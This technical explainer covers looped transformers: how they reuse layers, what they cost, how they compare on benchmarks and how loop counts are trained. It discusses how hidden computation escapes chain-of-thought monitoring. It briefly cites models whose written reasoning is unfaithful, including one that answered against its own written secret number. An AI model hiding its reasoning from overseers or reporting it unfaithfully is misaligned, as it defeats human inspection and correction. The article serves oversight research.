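# Looped transformers and the difficulty of inspecting their hidden computation

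## How an ordinary transformer produces a token, and which of its reasoning can be read

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, is a language model that runs its data through the same group of layers several times before producing each piece of text. An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses each layer once. Looping lets a model compute for longer without storing more parameters or writing out intermediate steps. Researchers have studied the idea since at least 2018, and it became publicly controversial in 2026, after press reports that OpenAI had used it in its model GPT-6 Astra. The dispute is about oversight, because developers rely heavily on the text a model writes while working on a problem to understand what it is doing, and looping adds computation that does not appear in that text.

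How much that matters depends on what an ordinary transformer already does out of sight, which is a good deal.

### One token's way through the layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used a list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. For each token in a prompt such as "42 + 20 - 15 =", the model looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents that token. The first layer changes the vector and passes it to the second layer, and so on through the last layer. The vector at a token's position between two layers is called the hidden state of that position.

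In the 2017 base transformer, the hidden state was 512 numbers long at every layer. Looping depends on this constant length, because it lets an engineer feed the output of a late layer back into an early one.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions. The layer computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and of all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

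$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A mask removes later positions, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The other part of the layer, the feed-forward network, treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector they received, so the hidden state accumulates results from layer to layer.

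The entries of all these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, every layer has its own weights, which makes the model an untied transformer. That model was built for translation and had two stacks of six layers. Most of today's language models have a single stack with many more layers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on whether models will stop reasoning in text, gives 94 layers for the open model Qwen3-235B.

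After the last layer, a matrix $W$ turns the final hidden state $h_t$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. It does not process the earlier tokens again, because it has kept their keys and values in the key-value cache. The cache stores each layer's keys and values separately, and a new token's attention in layer 20 uses those that earlier tokens produced in layer 20.

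So both the text and the cache carry information from one pass to the next. The cache is far larger than the text, and nobody can read it like a sentence. It carries results only to higher layers. A result that layer 20 computes at one position is available to later positions from layer 21 upward, but never to their lower layers.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue from this that a model will eventually run out of layers if it has to track something that changes with each input. Each new state depends on the last one, so each update must happen in a deeper layer than the one before. In their example, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, first gave advice on footwear for a river bank and then, when asked about a cash machine, said one was highly likely at "this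 bank". They explain this using measurements that other researchers made on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B. Its deep layers had settled on the river while its shallow layers still held a mixture of both meanings, and the shallow layers of later tokens could not access the settled meaning. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often. They also cite a proof that some tracking problems over $n$ inputs need only about $\log n$ layers, though the proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The limit therefore applies to step-by-step updating in general, but a particular problem may have a shortcut that needs fewer layers.

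### A sum done silently, and the same sum written out

The prompt "42 + 20 - 15 =" requires two steps of arithmetic. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how well models answer such sums with a single token and no working. Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, got 93.2% right on sums of the form A + B − C and 99.4% on A + B + C, with operands from 0 to 100, so it can evidently do two steps in one pass. But its accuracy depends on the form of the sum. It got only 29.6% right on A − B + C, while its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B, got 97.7%.

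The model can do this kind of arithmetic at the last position, without first working out 62 at the token "20" and subtracting 15 later. Mamidanna and colleagues tested this on A + B + C by removing parts of the computation. They replaced the hidden states after the first 15 layers with averages over many prompts that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere, which removes any information a position held about the others. The model still answered correctly, but accuracy collapsed when they extended the replacement to a sixteenth layer. They then restricted attention so that only the last position could receive information from the rest of the prompt, and only in two layers. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model had solved.

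The lower half of the stack need not do any adding. The model moves the numbers to the end of the prompt within a short span of layers and does the arithmetic there, in the upper layers. These cuts cannot show whether those layers compute the intermediate sum separately before they handle the last number. The pattern does not hold for every kind of question. Mamidanna and colleagues note that earlier studies of two-step factual questions found a different one, in which a first answer forms in early layers and then moves to the final position for the second step. In either case, the output alone, such as "47", does not show how the model computed it.

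If the model first writes "42 + 20 = 62", the result 62 leaves the top of the stack as a token and enters the next pass at the bottom as an embedding, where every layer can use it. The model can then use the whole stack for the subtraction. Writing text brings a finished result back to the bottom of the stack, which the cache cannot do, and the model can repeat this as often as the problem requires.

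Writing out the steps helps a lot on problems that need several of them. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and now very old model, on school math word problems. It solved 16.5% of the test problems when trained to answer immediately and 42.9% when trained to write out its steps first, which took about 25 tokens per problem. Current models score far higher, but this comparison uses the same model and changes only whether it writes out its steps.

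Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought. It is useful to an inspector because it is in words and because a long enough calculation in an ordinary transformer has to pass through it. However, it can be incomplete or unfaithful. Hao and colleagues cite work in which models wrote one line of reasoning and used another. Mozer and colleagues show a Gemini 3 model that wrote down 42 as its secret number and then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

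### Three ways to compute without writing

A token can carry about 15 bits, according to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 40,960, roughly 2,700 times as many. These figures measure capacity, not how much of the information the model needs, and *13 Arguments* raises the objection that whatever is lost at the token may be superfluous. Still, the ratio explains why engineers keep looking for ways to feed the hidden state itself back into the model. They have three methods, which differ in what is fed back and where it goes.

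Looping in depth keeps the hidden state at its own position. The state comes up through a group of layers, returns to the bottom of that group and goes through again. With $F$ for the group and $h_t^{(r)}$ for the state of token $t$ after $r$ loops, the bare form is

$$h_t^{(r+1)} = F\big(h_t^{(r)}\big)$$

with attention to earlier tokens inside $F$ as usual. What passes from one loop to the next is the hidden state of a single token. Once the model has emitted the next token, the new pass starts from the text and the cache, exactly as in an untied transformer. Since no extra channel runs from token to token, training can still process all the tokens of a text at once. Mozer and colleagues draw a less welcome conclusion from the same fact. A state that changes with every input still climbs the stack, so looping in depth raises the ceiling on state tracking and does not remove it.

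Hidden-state feedback along the sequence works differently, and its best-known example is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, the method that Hao and colleagues proposed. At the point where an ordinary model would pick a token, Coconut leaves out the picking and uses the last hidden state as the embedding of the next position. The input sequence then reads

$$e(x_1),\ \dots,\ e(x_i),\ h_i,\ h_{i+1},\ \dots$$

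where $e(x)$ is the embedding of a token $x$. Each silent step carries a complete final hidden state into the bottom layer of the next position, in addition to the cache. For as long as the silent stretch lasts, there are no words to read at all.

On the school mathematics problems, GPT-2 scored 34.1% with six of these silent steps, about two thirds of the way from its score when answering immediately to its score when writing out all its reasoning. The vectors account for only part of that gain, since the model reached 24.1% with meaningless "pause" tokens in their place and the same training schedule. That schedule, which begins with written reasoning and removes the written steps one stage at a time, was essential. Without it, Coconut scored 14.4%, no better than a model that does not reason at all. Training is also slow because $n$ silent steps need $n+1$ sequential passes.

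Classic recurrence is older than the transformer. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a state as it goes,

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

with the same function $f$ at each step. The state has a fixed size and has to hold everything the network will remember, whereas the key-value cache grows with every token and keeps an entry for each. The network can therefore carry a line of computation across an entire document without any of it surfacing as text, and the number of successive updates has no limit except the length of the document. Vaswani and colleagues gave up this kind of recurrence because its steps must run in order, which prevents parallel training within a text. The "recurrent" in "recurrent-depth transformer" refers to the same habit of applying one function over and over, but the repetition runs up through the layers of one token and not along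 the sequence.

### What people mean by "neuralese"

In public debate, the word "neuralese" can refer to any of these, and occasionally to something else. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy published on the forum LessWrong, notes that safety researchers talk past each other because some mean indefinitely long chains of recurrent activations and others mean an alien language written in ordinary tokens. The scenario *AI 2027*, which did much to popularize the word, used it for a hidden state that is passed back to the early layers. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces that passage and its accompanying picture, which is the diagram of Coconut. *13 Arguments* presents Coconut and a looped model as steps in the same direction. *What is neuralese?*, an essay published within a day of the first report on GPT-6 Astra, describes the reuse of internal layers as a "neuralese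 recurrent loop".

*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* describes two competing definitions of "neuralese". One covers any recurrence that does not pass through natural language, so a model that runs its layers twice qualifies. The other requires the number of serial steps between one piece of readable text and the next to exceed a threshold, however the model performs them, so a stack of a thousand separate layers might qualify while a short stack run twice would not. The essay favours the categorical rule as easier to enforce, but reports that most technical experts prefer the threshold and criticises the lack of an agreed number. *13 Arguments* suggests 10,000 serial operations and counts 470 in a single pass through Qwen3-235B, so a model would have to run a stack of that size more than 21 times per token to qualify. A reader therefore learns very little from the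 statement that a system "uses neuralese" unless the writer also says what the system carries forward and for how many steps.

An inspector of an untied transformer can examine its chain of thought and the hidden states between its layers. Each layer has its own weights and runs once per token, so a finding about layer 17 applies to one place in the computation. Reusing layers complicates both kinds of evidence. More computation fits between one written token and the next, so the model may write down less of it. The same weights also act on the state in every loop, so a finding about a layer may hold in one loop and fail in another. Reuse could also help, since the state must return after each loop to a form that the same layers can process again, which might make it more regular and easier to decode. How reuse affects inspection is thus partly an empirical question, and the answer depends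 on how engineers build the loop.

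## How a looped transformer reuses its layers

Most studies of the internals of looped models examine Huginn or Ouro. Huginn is the clearer example of the design because each part has its own layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) and released its weights, code and training data. Of its eight layers, two form the prelude and run once at the start, four form the recurrent block and run as many times as the operator chooses, and two form the coda and run once at the end.

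### From prompt to probabilities in Huginn

Huginn first passes the token embeddings through the prelude. The output, $\mathbf{e}$, has 5,280 numbers for each position and stays the same for the rest of the computation. The recurrent block also needs a state to work on, and Huginn fills the starting state $\mathbf{s}_0$ with random noise, so before the first loop the state contains nothing about the prompt. Each loop computes a new state from $\mathbf{e}$ and the previous state. After $r$ loops the coda converts the last state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

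$$\mathbf{e}=P(\mathbf{x}),\qquad \mathbf{s}_0\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\sigma^2 I),\qquad \mathbf{s}_i=R(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{s}_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad \mathbf{p}=C(\mathbf{s}_r)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the sequence of tokens, and $P$, $R$ and $C$ are the prelude, the recurrent block and the coda. (The paper's own formula has $R$ in the last step, evidently a misprint, since its text assigns that step to the coda.)

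The layers inside $R$ accept one vector per position, but each loop has two to offer, the state and $\mathbf{e}$. Huginn places them end to end, which makes 10,560 numbers, and multiplies the result by a matrix $A$, the adapter, which brings it back to 5,280. This is the same as multiplying each vector by its own matrix and adding the results:

$$A\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{s}\\ \mathbf{e}\end{bmatrix}=A_s\,\mathbf{s}+A_e\,\mathbf{e}$$

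Training therefore determines how much of each vector enters the loop. Adding $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ is the special case in which neither matrix changes its vector. Geiping and colleagues found that addition worked as well as the adapter in small models, but the adapter worked best in large ones. The adapter's output goes through the four layers, and a final step rescales the numbers before the next loop.

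An adapter can also block the incoming state. In one of two training runs that Geiping and colleagues abandoned, the model learned early on to ignore this state and predicted text as well with one loop as with 32.

Input injection means supplying the embedded prompt again at every loop. Geiping and colleagues justify it by comparison with gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in small steps and uses the data at each one. An ancient rule for finding square roots illustrates this. To find the root of $y$, take any positive guess $x$ and replace it with the average of $x$ and $y/x$, then repeat. For $y=20$, a first guess of 5 gives 4.5 and then 4.472, which is correct to three decimals. A first guess of 1 reaches the same number after a few more rounds. The starting guess hardly matters because $y$ enters every round. If $y$ entered only at the start, later rounds could use only the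 information about $y$ that remained in the guess. Huginn's random starting state is meant to encourage the same independence from the starting point.

The effective depth of a looped model is the number of layer applications a token passes through, counting a reused layer each time:

$$\text{effective depth}=l_P+r\,l_R+l_C$$

where $l_P$, $l_R$ and $l_C$ are the numbers of layers in the prelude, the recurrent block and the coda. With 32 loops, the average during its training, Huginn's effective depth is $2+4\times 32+2=132$. That is deeper than the much larger Qwen3-235B. With 64 loops Huginn would reach 260, still with eight stored layers. Effective depth says how long a chain of operations the model can run, and nothing about whether it makes use of the chain. The abandoned run also had a depth of 132.

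### What an equally deep untied model would cost

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters: about 1.5 billion in its recurrent block, another 1.5 billion in its prelude and coda together, and 0.5 billion in its embedding table. An untied model of the same shape, with a separate block for each of the 32 loops, would need 48 billion parameters for those blocks and about 50 billion in total.

Looping doesn't reduce computation, because the hardware still has to carry out all 132 layer applications in order, whether or not their weights repeat. Geiping and colleagues therefore compare Huginn's computing needs with those of a 50-billion-parameter model when it runs and a 32-billion-parameter model during training. The training figure is presumably lower because training sends corrections back through only the last eight loops. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fair comparison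 for Huginn would be a model with 112 billion parameters, but that figure comes from multiplying all 3.5 billion of Huginn's parameters by 32, including those in the embedding table, prelude and coda, which run only once.

Looping does not by itself shrink the key-value cache either. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains why using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. The first layer receives a different hidden state in each loop, so it produces different keys and values each time, and later tokens need both sets. The cache is therefore as large as that of an untied model with 44 layers. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) states that the delay before each token also grows in proportion to the loop count, and describes many looped designs as impractical for phones and other devices with little memory.

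Engineers can recover some of the memory by letting loops share cache entries, with mixed results. Nanbeige's developers tried it and got a worse model. Huginn could share entries without any retraining. When its cache had room for only four loops' worth of entries, so that later loops overwrote earlier ones, it scored 5.86 on a conversation benchmark, against 5.63 under standard settings. For Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, the outcome depended on which loop's entries were kept. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping only the last of the four loops' entries while the model wrote its answer changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 78.92% to 78.85%. Keeping only the first loop's entries lowered it to 18.73%. The model needed all four sets while reading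 the prompt, and sharing them at that stage lowered its score by more than ten points.

A looped model has as few parameters as a shallow model but needs roughly as much computation to run as a deep one. The smaller parameter count is still useful because it lets the model fit on smaller machines and reduces the traffic between chips during training.

### Where the loop sits and what it carries

Raschka and others trace the design to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018. It applied one transformer layer repeatedly and could stop after a different number of loops for each token. The motivation was as much theoretical as practical, since a network that can repeat a step indefinitely can in principle carry out any computation. Other researchers soon shared weights between layers simply to make models smaller. Later designs differ in which layers they repeat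 and how they feed the prompt into those layers.

Ouro loops its whole stack of layers, with no separate prelude or coda. It sends the embedded prompt through the stack four times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers. Zhu and colleagues built the 2.6-billion-parameter version by duplicating those layers partway through training, for a total of 48. An output head can produce token probabilities after every pass, and a small trained gate can select those from a pass before the fourth.

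Loopie, which Gao and colleagues released in July 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward part of a layer consists of many parallel networks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. The larger Loopie stores 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion per token. Loopie repeats each layer before moving to the next (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3), while Ouro runs through all the layers and then starts again (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3). Gao and colleagues call Loopie's order layer-loop and Ouro's model-loop. When they trained the smaller Loopie both ways, layer-loop did slightly worse at first but did better after about 1.2 trillion tokens. Layer-loop is also easier to spread over many chips, since a layer finishes all its repetitions before the data moves on.

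The order in which layers repeat affects what an inspector can see. Ouro reaches the top of its stack after every loop, so an inspector can read out the answer it would have given at that point. Loopie repeats each layer before moving to the next, so it reaches the top only once. When its third layer has finished its second repetition, for example, the fourth has not yet run, so there is no provisional answer to read.

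Some developers convert an existing untied model into a looped one instead of training from scratch. LoopUS was converted from Qwen3-1.7B, and Rec-OLMo from a version of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Conversion saves most of the cost of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Nanbeige's developers tried both methods and got the better model by training from scratch.

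*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) sorts looped models by how the prompt reaches the loop. In a carry loop, the embedded prompt is the starting state, and each later loop receives only the previous loop's output. In a re-read loop, the model supplies the prompt again in each loop, as Huginn does with $\mathbf{e}$. Ouro and LoopUS have carry loops, while Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae have re-read loops. Parcae is a 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight layers in each of its three parts. Nanbeige and Loopie feed back only the hidden state, so by the same test they have carry loops too.

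| Model | Layers outside the loop | Layers inside | Loops | Effective depth | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2 + 2 | 4 | 32 on average | 132 | re-read |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 + 8 | 8 | 8 on average | 80 | re-read |
| Rec-OLMo | 4 + 4 | 6 | 16 on average | 104 | re-read |
| Ouro-1.4B | none | 24 | 4 | 96 | carry |
| Ouro-2.6B | none | 48 | 4 | 192 | carry |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 2 + 1 | 25 | up to 20 | up to 503 | carry |
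| Nanbeige4.2-3B | none | 22 | 2 | 44 | carry |
| Loopie-20B | none | 27 | 2 | 54 | carry |

The loop counts for Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo are averages because their developers varied the number at random during training. The depths follow from the layer counts and can't be judged from the number of loops alone, since Ouro-2.6B with four loops is deeper than Huginn with 32.

A carry loop has to preserve whatever it will still need from the prompt in the same state it is computing on, while a re-read loop can overwrite its state freely because it reads the prompt again. Olszowiec and colleagues tested the difference by adding random noise to the state at the entrance of the loop. Noise four times as large as the state reduced every carry model's output to broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large left the re-read models mostly unaffected. In a carry loop the entry state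 is the prompt, so the noise destroys it, whereas a re-read loop starts from noise anyway. The experiment confirms that the two designs keep the prompt in different places, but it is weaker evidence about which one better withstands damage elsewhere.

### Benchmark results at equal size

Geiping and colleagues trained a second model with the same layers and data as Huginn but only one pass through the recurrent block. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored higher than the single-pass model on all nine benchmarks they report. It solved 9.0% of the problems in GSM8K, compared with 1.8% for the single-pass model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, Huginn scored 48.8% and the single-pass model scored 37.3%.

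They conclude that looping helps most on harder tasks and give the ARC Challenge set, a collection of difficult school science questions, as an example. Their figures do not support that example, because the gain was 2.2 points on ARC Challenge and 7.4 on SciQ, which they describe as straightforward recall. GSM8K fits the claim much better. The twin was also at a disadvantage by design, since it had as many parameters as Huginn but used far less computation per token. The comparison therefore shows that looping improves performance, but not whether another use of the same computing time would have improved it more.

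After training on about 800 billion tokens, Huginn scored 34.8% on GSM8K under strict marking and 42.1% under marking that was lenient about answer format. OLMo-7B-0724, an untied model with twice the parameters and more than three times the training data, scored 28.9% under both. The newer OLMo-2 scored 66.2% under lenient marking. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, Huginn scored only 31.4%, against 60.6% for OLMo-2. In all these GSM8K tests, the models wrote out their steps before answering. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed the written steps, extra loops did not make up for the loss.

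With a single loop, the finished Huginn solved none of the GSM8K problems, and on most benchmarks it was hardly better than it had been after 180 billion tokens. The training after that point therefore helped mainly when the model used more loops. The number of loops it needs varies with the task. It came close to its best HellaSwag score with eight loops, while its GSM8K score kept improving well beyond eight.

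Ouro's results are much stronger, partly because it trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Zhu and colleagues compare it with untied models several times its size:

| Benchmark | Ouro-1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
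| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency, which is fair, but the gain does not extend to compute. With four passes, Ouro-2.6B uses about as much compute per token as an untied model with 10.4 billion parameters, and therefore more than Qwen3-8B. However, Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Ouro. The training data also differed. Ouro's later stages leaned heavily on mathematics and worked answers, which may explain part of the very large gap on MATH-500. After both models were trained further to reason in writing, Qwen3-8B scored 73.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and Ouro scored 64.7%.

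*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) treats such comparisons as trading computation for accuracy. Ouro-2.6B, trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method, solved 26.7% of the 2026 AIME problems, while Qwen3-4B, trained with a more standard method, solved 3.3%. Besides this difference in training, the looped model again used substantially more computation per token.

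### What repetition is good for

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of reuse. They trained small models on arithmetic expressions written with the operators in front, so that "+ * a b c" stands for (a × b) + c, and had them give the result modulo 23 without writing out intermediate steps. Every model in the main comparison applied 12 layers per token. One had 12 separate layers, and the others repeated a smaller set of layers.

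On expressions with 24 operations, the model with 12 separate layers got 34.8% right. Three layers looped four times got 92.2% with a quarter of the layers and the same computation per token, and two layers looped six times got 78.0%. Six layers looped twice got only 35.1%, and on expressions with 16 operations they did worse than the 12 separate layers, with 88.5% against 94.4%. The task suits looping because evaluating a nested expression means applying a few rules repeatedly, and a model with separate layers has to learn those rules again in each layer where it needs them.

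Looping did not increase how much models could memorize when Zhu and colleagues tested them on invented biographies. Looped and unlooped models both stored about two bits of information per parameter. This is consistent with Huginn's weak MMLU score, though Huginn's short training could also explain the score. Adding a relevant fact to the prompt raised accuracy on science questions by 11.0 points for Huginn, 12.6 for the untied Pythia-12B, and 11.6 for OLMo-7B-0724. Geiping and colleagues take Huginn's gain to mean that it reasons well and has memorized little, but the other models' larger gains weaken that evidence.

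According to Zhu and colleagues, Saunshi and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that looped models can match much deeper untied ones on reasoning tasks. Together with the arithmetic experiment, this suggests that effective depth matters more than the number of distinct layers for some kinds of reasoning. The number of parameters seems to limit how much knowledge a model can store, however often it uses them.

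### More loops or more parameters

With a fixed compute budget for pre-training, a developer can run the same layers $N$ times or train a model with $N$ times the parameters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model usually performs better. Raschka describes more mixed results for Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design in which a router sets how many loops each token gets. At equal training compute, the ordinary transformer was best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. At larger sizes the looped design caught up and often did better, especially with small compute budgets, and at the largest budget several of the results were nearly equal. Because the looped design skips loops for some tokens, it can train on more text with the same compute, so part of its advantage may come from extra data.

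With Loopie, Gao and colleagues tried to overturn the rule for large models. They began with an untied mixture-of-experts model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 48 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. They halved the number of layers to 24 and ran each one twice. This kept the amount of computation in the layers the same but reduced the memory that training needs for intermediate results, because their software stores these once per layer, however often the layer runs. Each chip could then process twice as much text at a time, which made it more efficient. They used the time saved to train a bigger model, with 27 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers, sized so that a training step took about as long as before.

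They then trained Loopie and the untied model on 800 billion tokens each. Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks was lower than the untied model's until about 600 billion tokens, and higher from then on. The looped model also did better in all four additional pairs of smaller models.

The two sides matched in training time on the same hardware, but Loopie performed about 1.42 times as much computation in its layers:

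$$\frac{27\times 2\times 2304^2}{48\times 2048^2}\approx 1.42$$

Gao and colleagues are open about this, and the comparison may be the most relevant one for a company that pays for computing by the hour. It does not show that a reused layer is as good as a new one when both models do the same amount of arithmetic. The advantage also depends on how efficiently the hardware ran the untied model, although the researchers searched for the fastest configuration of each model.

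After further training to reason in writing, Loopie performs well, but its results don't support everything its developers claim for it. It beats Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking on one of the 15 benchmarks they report for both models, ties on one and loses on 13, mostly by a few points. They stress that Loopie needed only 3.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, against Qwen's 36 trillion. The 3.5 trillion excludes another 2 trillion tokens of worked examples and instructions, used in a later stage they call supervised pre-training.

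They stopped at two loops because of another test on small models. They compared running each layer $N$ times with having $N$ times as many layers, and found that the benefit of looping was greatest at two and fell off quickly after that. Nanbeige's developers also settled on two, because further loops brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a way to train mixture-of-experts models with more loops, in models of about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more loops may be worthwhile where the computation for running the model is cheap.

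For now, training costs keep loop counts low in the larger models, so their effective depth also stays low. Loopie applies 54 layers to each token, six more than the untied model it was designed to outperform.

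## How the number of loops is trained and chosen

Nanbeige and Loopie run two loops for every token, in training and in use. A fixed count is simplest, but it uses as much computation on an easy token as on a hard one. Huginn's developers varied the count at random during training so that an operator could choose it later. Ouro's developers trained a small gate to pick a stopping point for each token. These choices also affect inspection, because they determine after which loops the model had to make a prediction.

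### Random loop counts in Huginn

For each small batch of training text, Geiping and colleagues drew a loop count $r$ in two steps:

$$\tau\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\log \bar r-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2},\ \sigma^2\right),\qquad r\sim\text{Poisson}(e^{\tau})+1,\qquad \bar r=32,\ \sigma=\tfrac12$$

The first draw sets an average for the batch, and the second gives a whole number around it. Most counts fall somewhat below 32, but the distribution has a long upper tail. By this formula, about 6% of draws exceed 64 loops, and about one in a thousand gives four or fewer.

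The model runs all $r$ loops and predicts the next tokens. Backpropagation then works backward through the computation to find how each weight should change, which requires storing the intermediate results of every layer it passes through. For a batch with 100 loops, that would take a great deal of memory. Geiping and colleagues therefore backpropagate through only the last eight loops, so the memory and computation needed for the backward pass no longer depend on $r$. The prelude's weights are still updated, because its output enters each of those eight loops.

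This training lets Huginn run at loop counts that were rare in training. The recurrent block receives the prompt and a state, but not the number of loops that have passed or remain. Since the loops may stop after 20 or after 50 during training, the block does best if it produces a state that the coda can use and that further loops do not spoil. The random starting state also encourages this. When Geiping and colleagues gave the block the current loop number, the resulting models could not run beyond their trained counts.

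Because the backward pass covers only the last eight loops, training also never directly rewards an earlier loop for preparing something that helps much later. Such preparation could still arise indirectly, since all loops share their weights.

The number of loops that improve Huginn's accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the task. On ARC Challenge, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question. It levelled off at about 20 loops with one worked example, and at 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

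### Ouro's exit gate

The Universal Transformer uses adaptive computation time, a method Alex Graves devised for recurrent neural networks, to stop each token separately. After each loop, the model computes a halting probability for every token and adds it to that token's running total. When the total comes close to one, the model carries that token's state forward unchanged while it continues to update those that have not stopped.

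Ouro's gate works with a probability for each possible exit. After loop $r$, it turns the hidden state into a number $\lambda_r$ between 0 and 1, the probability of stopping there if the token has not stopped earlier. With four loops, the probability of stopping at exactly loop $r$ is

$$p_r=\lambda_r\prod_{j<r}(1-\lambda_j)\ \text{ for } r<4,\qquad p_4=(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)(1-\lambda_3)$$

Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after the first three loops:

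| Loop | $\lambda_r$ | Probability of stopping here | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | – | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27 | 1.00 |

The expected loop count is 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.27 + 4 × 0.27 = 2.71. When the model is in use, the operator sets a threshold, and the token exits at the first loop where the cumulative probability reaches it, not at a loop drawn at random. Here a threshold of 0.4 gives loop 2, and 0.5 gives loop 3.

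Zhu and colleagues trained the gate together with the rest of the model. For each token, training minimizes

$$\sum_{r=1}^{4}p_r\,\ell_r\;-\;\beta H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{r=1}^{4}p_r\log p_r$$

The error $\ell_r$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token after loop $r$. The first term averages these errors, weighted by the exit probabilities, so a loop with a higher exit probability receives more training. Used alone, this term pushes all the exit probability to the last loop, because later loops usually predict slightly better. The gate shifts towards them, and the extra training then improves them further.

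The entropy $H(p)$ counteracts this. It is zero when all the probability is on one loop and reaches its maximum, $\log 4\approx1.39$, when the four loops are equally likely. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight given to entropy. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1 at first and 0.05 later. For fixed expected errors $\ell_r$, the best exit probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\ell_r/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.05$, a loop should therefore get about 7.4 times the probability of another loop if its expected error is 0.1 lower, but only about 1.2 times if it is 0.01 lower. When extra loops barely reduce the expected error, the best probabilities are nearly equal.

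In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained only the gate to predict whether another loop would reduce the error. They describe the training label as near one when the model should continue and near zero when it should stop. With the constants they give, however, a loop that brings no improvement gets a label of $\sigma(-0.25)\approx0.44$, which only slightly favors stopping. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second stage still raised the MMLU score from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 loops per token.

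*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) disputes that Ouro's exit loop depends on difficulty. In the pre-trained models, most tokens exit at loop 2 or loop 3, depending on the threshold, and usually at a similar loop to neighbouring tokens. Exit probability spread evenly over four loops would produce much the same pattern, since the cumulative probability would reach 0.5 at loop 2 and 0.75 at loop 3.

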